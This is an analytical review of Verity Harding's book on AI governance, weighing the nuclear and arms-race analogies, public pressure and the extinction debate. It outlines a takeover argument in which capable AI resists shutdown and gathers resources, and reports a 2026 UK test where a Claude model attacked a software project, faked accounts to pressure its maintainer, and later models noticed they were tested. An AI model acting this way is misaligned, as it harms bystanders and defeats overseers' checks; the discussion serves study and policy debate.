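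Aylett also finds organisation missing from the book. She writes that the labour movement "as an engine of democratic involvement" gets "zero mentions". Taken literally, this seems wrong, since Scialom reports the book's advice to join a union. He also describes a passage on working conditions at Amazon, in which a manager compares the job to being "sort of like a robot but in human form". But Aylett is asking for much more than a line of advice to individuals. She wants unions treated as a force that shapes technology, and points to the draft law on AI at work from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of unions.

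The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 supports Harding. The writers, who had no special technical knowledge, went on strike in May, partly over AI, and in September won a contract under which studios cannot credit AI as an author or make writers use it. They had the leverage that Chesterman says users lack, because they could stop film and television production. He regards the strike as an exception in a country where unions are weak, but it is still a better model for Harding's readers than ICANN, because people whose work AI would change won limits on it directly.

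### Facial recognition as a first limit

Harding's most specific proposal is to decide early how AI "will not be used", and she thinks quick progress is possible on AI-enabled surveillance. Good Reading's *AI Needs You by Verity Harding* (2024) describes one of her examples. In 2022, a New York concert venue turned away a woman who was with her young daughter, after facial recognition identified the woman as a lawyer connected with a case against the venue's owner.

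Police forces use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by. Software converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how closely it resembles the faces on a watchlist. The system alerts an officer when the resemblance passes a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the police find more of the people they want but also stop more people by mistake.

A ban on scanning crowds is a sensible place to begin because, like the fourteen-day rule, it covers one recognisable activity, and people can have a view on it without knowing how the software works. Scialom notes that Harding calls for a crackdown but later concedes that such surveillance is legal in most places and that companies will build more of it if customers want it. He concludes that there is "zero prospect" of swift action. But the legality of a practice is a reason to change the law, as the European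 Union has done. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions that include searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes. The Commission had proposed the rule in April 2021, so Harding was right that a limit was achievable but optimistic to expect it quickly.

Britain has moved more slowly. Privacy International's *PI response to inquiry of UK JCHR on human rights and AI* (2025) complains that nobody has applied any legal framework or safeguards to facial recognition, although it has been used in the country since at least 2017. That goes too far, because in 2020 the Court of Appeal relied on privacy, data protection and equality law to rule against South Wales Police. But those are general laws that leave much to each force's discretion. Unions have also taken up the issue. Morning Star's *Facial recognition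 rollout must be reviewed amid racial bias, trade unionists demand* reports that delegates at a TUC conference for Black workers objected that the cameras wrongly identify people with darker skin as criminals.

### Public pressure in 2026

Halpern doubted in November 2024 that public opinion would have much influence. She cited Ipsos surveys in which more than 70 per cent of Americans wanted safety standards for AI and 83 per cent did not trust its developers to act responsibly, but wrote that "public concern is no match for corporate dollars". Her European example is less bleak, since the EU passed binding rules in the AI Act even though technology companies had spent more than €100 million in a single year trying to keep them voluntary.

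AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought progress was too slow. The poll cannot show that policymakers are paying attention. Public opinion already strongly favoured regulation in 2023, and Congress did not respond with a broad AI safety law.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are better evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). The campaign issues fit Harding's argument well because voters knew them from their own households and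 needed no technical training to judge them.

It is less clear how much AI affected the results. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, which counts against Halpern's claim that corporate money always wins. It considered strong legislation much more likely than before, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature. Public pressure has therefore changed what American politicians talk about and may have improved the chances of a law, but it has not yet produced one. Campaign groups with their own money also contributed to this change, which again suggests that a reader who wants to influence AI policy should join a group before writing to Congress.

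### How reviewers received the book

The warmest detailed review is by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. On Goodreads, he called the book "truly additive" in a debate that kept recycling the same arguments. He particularly liked how the histories show the worse paths governments could have taken, since a successful policy tends to look inevitable afterwards. Furman also endorsed the book for its publisher, so he is not a disinterested critic, but he gives reasons for his praise.

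Newspaper reviewers also praised the book. John Thornhill of the Financial Times described Harding as "bilingual in politics and tech", and Gaby Hinsliff in the Guardian found the book "timely and fascinating", according to extracts printed by its publisher, Princeton University Press. The publisher's extracts leave out some reviewers' reservations. They include Halpern's description of the book as "eminently readable" but not her remark, in the same sentence, that Harding is "perhaps a bit too hopefully" suggesting that AI's development need not be an unchecked race. They also include Kirkus Reviews' praise for the book's "compelling and engaging" arguments, but not the reviewer's doubt that global talks could take place in the present political climate.

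Harding thinks the United States must start those talks, and Kirkus agrees. Chesterman finds her strongest when she argues that innovators cannot be left to decide the future alone, but he sees little sign of the American leadership she hopes for. He also thinks she could have chosen better examples, such as water systems and the electricity grid, where public utilities spread the benefits of a technology widely.

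Ordinary readers were a little less enthusiastic. The 258 ratings on one Goodreads page average about 3.5 out of five, and several reviewers there complain that a book with AI in its title contains so little about it. Scialom admired the history and would have given the book nine out of ten if its title had promised an account of how the world got here. He wanted proposals on taxing technology companies, on helping people who lose their jobs, and on AI's demand for electricity. Furman sees the lack of a detailed programme as a commitment to a process in which government, business and the public all take part. That fairly describes Harding's aim, but it leaves readers who want to write to their MP with few specific laws to ask for.

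## The atomic bomb comparison and the risk of human extinction

Harding proposes few specific laws, but she bluntly criticizes the public debate. She argues that the atomic bomb is the wrong model for AI, that superintelligence will not wipe out humanity, and that worrying about extinction takes money away from work on existing harms. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. There is also some tension between them, because one of the best arguments against racing to build AI depends on a danger that Harding dismisses.

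### AI and the bomb

According to Chesterman, supporters of the comparison with nuclear technology have included academics, heads of technology companies and the UN secretary-general. Some wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

Harding objects mainly to the comparison's political effects. In a WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), she says that casting AI as a lethal weapon makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety and on sharing the benefits. *Today's AI Threat* (CISAC, 2024), from a Stanford research centre, contains a similar warning and suggests that nuclear winter, the slower and less direct damage that would follow the explosions, is a better comparison than the explosions themselves.

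Chesterman objects to the comparison because the technologies differ. Nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and particular materials, which are unevenly distributed around the world, whereas "AI" is a loose term for technology with very wide uses. A nuclear bomb is expensive to build and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither.

This contrast holds better for using AI than for building it. Training one of the most capable models takes an enormous data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who steals or downloads it can easily copy it. Once the file has spread, inspectors can do little about it, unlike an enrichment plant, which they can monitor for decades.

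Chesterman suggests that the biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI may be historical. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to seek the bomb, his listeners knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There has been no comparable demonstration of what AI can do, and governments have accordingly shown little interest in creating a powerful agency. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked only for a proposal for a small coordinating office.

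Yet Chesterman also thinks Harding could have found better examples of control in the limits on weapons of mass destruction, which have largely stayed unused and in the hands of states. Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Even the Outer Space Treaty, Harding's model of cooperation, is partly a nuclear arms control agreement.

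Harding seems to reject both the comparison of AI to the atomic bomb and the use of nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI, since the BCG Henderson Institute lists "why the analogy with nuclear arms control is 'counterproductive'" as a topic of her interview. She could reasonably reject the comparison and still learn from how governments restrained the bomb.

### Can a metaphor start an arms race?

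In The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* (2024), Harding said of the AI arms-race narrative, "There is some truth to that". Her Cambridge project published a collection of essays on the subject in June 2026, and in her own essay she accepts that competition between nations is inevitable, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

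She claims that describing the competition as an arms race makes it worse. Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race, with a finish line nobody can locate, will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, June 2026). If American officials speed up because they think China is racing, Chinese officials can take this as proof that America is racing and speed up too.

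Harding told Khalili that two groups had promoted the idea. One sincerely believed that AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands and wanted democracies to control it. The other opposed regulation and found China a convenient "bogeyman". She also blamed the leading laboratories, which gain power by presenting AI as so new and powerful that only they can manage it.

Arms-race language has reached official documents. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, found the phrase "in the AI arms race" in a directive that the American defence secretary signed in January 2026. The phrase appears in a passage about the design of computer systems, which treats the race as a settled fact. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, went further in the Financial Times. He wrote that the consequences of losing the race "are no longer theoretical", in a passage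 quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, and called for tighter limits on chip exports.

This shows that officials use the metaphor, but not that the metaphor makes them race. Harding herself recalled in *Beware the Squirrel* that in 2017 Xi Jinping announced his aim for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that Vladimir Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before the release of ChatGPT, which Harding treats as one trigger for the arms-race idea. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. If he is right, changing the vocabulary would leave most of the rivalry in place, though it might make leaders more willing to look for agreement.

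Harding wants policymakers to think of the space race instead, because it ended in rules that both sides accepted. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan draws the opposite lesson, that America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". An article in Lawfare criticises the plan for implying that AI has a finish line. The United States both reached the Moon first and signed the Outer Space Treaty, so Harding's reading and the plan's each have some basis, and the analogy cannot settle which policy is right.

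A stronger argument against racing is that winning could harm the winner. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They base this on the same assumptions that might tempt the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that even a selfish racer benefits from going fast. In a standard arms race, each country does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the prize could destroy whoever wins it, both may do better by holding back, provided that each can trust the other.

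The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026) is bleaker. It forecasts that states will race even when they think catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. The disagreement is largely about whether governments will fear catastrophe or defeat more.

Harding cannot easily use this argument, because she does not believe that superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone. Without that danger, winning looks much more attractive. The harms she described to Khalili are lost cooperation on security, food and disease, excessive government control of AI, and a world of "vassal states" that must each pick a superpower. Most of these would hurt the countries that are behind more than the two in front.

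She therefore proposes a coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain. It would have some bargaining power because South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But its members rely on American models and Chinese minerals, so using that power would also hurt them.

Harding thinks fierce competition and safe development can coexist, though she told Khalili that the language of a race does not help. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more worried in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), where he said that AI gets harder to keep safe as it becomes more of a race.

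### The case for and against extinction

"Superintelligence AI systems are not going to cause human extinction", Harding wrote in *Beware the Squirrel* on 17 May 2023, though she admitted that this was a risky claim to make. She still expected AI to be dangerous over the next decade, and feared that people would use it for jobs it could not do, for decisions that need human judgement, or in ways that upset the relationship between democratic governments and their citizens.

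She argued briefly that there was little or no evidence that AI could cause human extinction, noted that numerous AI experts reject the idea, and complained that nobody had clearly explained how it could happen "in the physical world". Thirteen days later, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hassabis, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite an earlier survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In August 2026 the chief AI officer of Google DeepMind, Harding's old laboratory, put the odds at "not zero", according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

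Experts are divided on the risk of extinction, and neither side can prove its case by counting signatures. Some of the people who warn of extinction also sell AI and may benefit when it sounds powerful.

Harding anticipated the reply that even a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction would justify great effort. She answered "sure", and said that people with a passion for the subject were welcome to study it. This answer is too casual, because with about eight billion people alive, a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 deaths on average. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a Nature editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, rests on the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. But the probability needs some basis, or the principle would apply to any invented catastrophe.

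Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the most uncompromising case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything, including AI research, and with present methods they may succeed.
2. Engineers do not write such a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, and many different goals would produce the same good scores.
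3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable system would tend to gather resources and resist being shut down.
4. A system far more capable than humanity would win a conflict, and people would die because its plans left no room for them.
5. The first serious failure would be the last, so engineers could not learn from it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the core of this reasoning to the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), and challenges each step of it.

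Most engineers would agree that training shapes a system's goals only indirectly. They disagree about how far those goals will stray from what developers wanted, and whether people will notice the errors in time to correct them. The claim that AI would win a conflict also assumes a large gap in ability. If many systems of similar strength exist, people might use some to keep others in check.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion about 33 per cent. That is well below the certainty in the book's title, but far from Harding's flat denial. Her question about the physical world also has at least a partial answer, because a system with internet access can write software, pay people and deceive them.

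### What the histories can answer

The difficulty in all three of Harding's cases was getting people to agree and then keep to the agreement. Rockets, embryos and domain names did not act on their own, so the fourteen-day limit on embryo research worked as long as British researchers followed it. An AI system, however, might break a rule that everyone who built it wanted it to follow. The three histories therefore cannot refute the technical claim that engineers may fail to control a superintelligent system.

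Harding's examples do bear on whether anyone has to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop its development, which would set a limit before anyone had crossed it, as the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did. Harding rejects their fears, but her examples give them some support on this point, because if democracies can decide what a technology is for, they can also decide that one version of it should not exist.

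### The British test of July 2026

When Harding wrote *Beware the Squirrel*, the worry that AI would act against people's wishes rested largely on theory, but there is now more evidence. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test it ran in July on Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

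Researchers then replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when they told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of this improvement would hold outside a test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

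The result supports the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, that training can produce behaviour developers did not want. It also shows that a model can describe an action as harmful and still take it. It offers much less support for the later steps. The model attacked one software project and did not overpower anyone, which is far short of defeating humanity. It also had internet access during the test, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The episode makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it gives no basis for estimating the probability of extinction.

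### Money and attention

Finally, Harding claims that fear of extinction does damage even if the danger is imaginary. She argued in the 2023 essay that there is "not infinite money" for research on AI safety and ethics. Technology companies spend far more on building AI than on studying its harms, so independent researchers depend on charities and governments. When these funders decide that extinction matters most, work on more urgent problems gets less money. She replied "Well, actually, it is" to critics who say that funding the two kinds of work is not a zero-sum game.

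Other versions of the distraction argument are about hype and corporate influence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one of these into premises and questions each one. For example, ChatGPT could have produced both the talk of extinction and the surge of investment in AI, so the talk may not have caused the investment. Harding's version is simpler and harder to dismiss, because money a grant-maker spends on one problem is not available for another.

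Hoes and Gilardi ran the best-known test of the argument, although they measured public opinion, not money. Their three online survey experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

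The items about extinction made people take that risk more seriously, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Respondents in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

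In the second experiment, however, the extinction items lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people forget about bias or unemployment. But they don't show how a foundation divides its budget or what a minister puts on an agenda, and Harding's complaint was chiefly about funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individual concern and institutional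 priorities.

The evidence is patchy, but it does not show the collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms that Harding's argument might suggest. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work centred on AI's present harms. These figures do not show what funders would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest charitable funder of research on catastrophic AI risks, had global health and farm animal welfare as its other main causes, so its grants for AI safety may have taken money from malaria nets more than from research on bias.

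Governments have behaved inconsistently. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, despite the alarm about extinction that spring. A few days later, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness.

Campaigners who want public support may have their own reasons to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

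The clearest case of one subject displacing another comes from the body that ran the July 2026 test. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Harding was right that subjects compete for space in a public body's remit. But the government justified the change by citing crime and national security, so fear of extinction was at most part of the reason.
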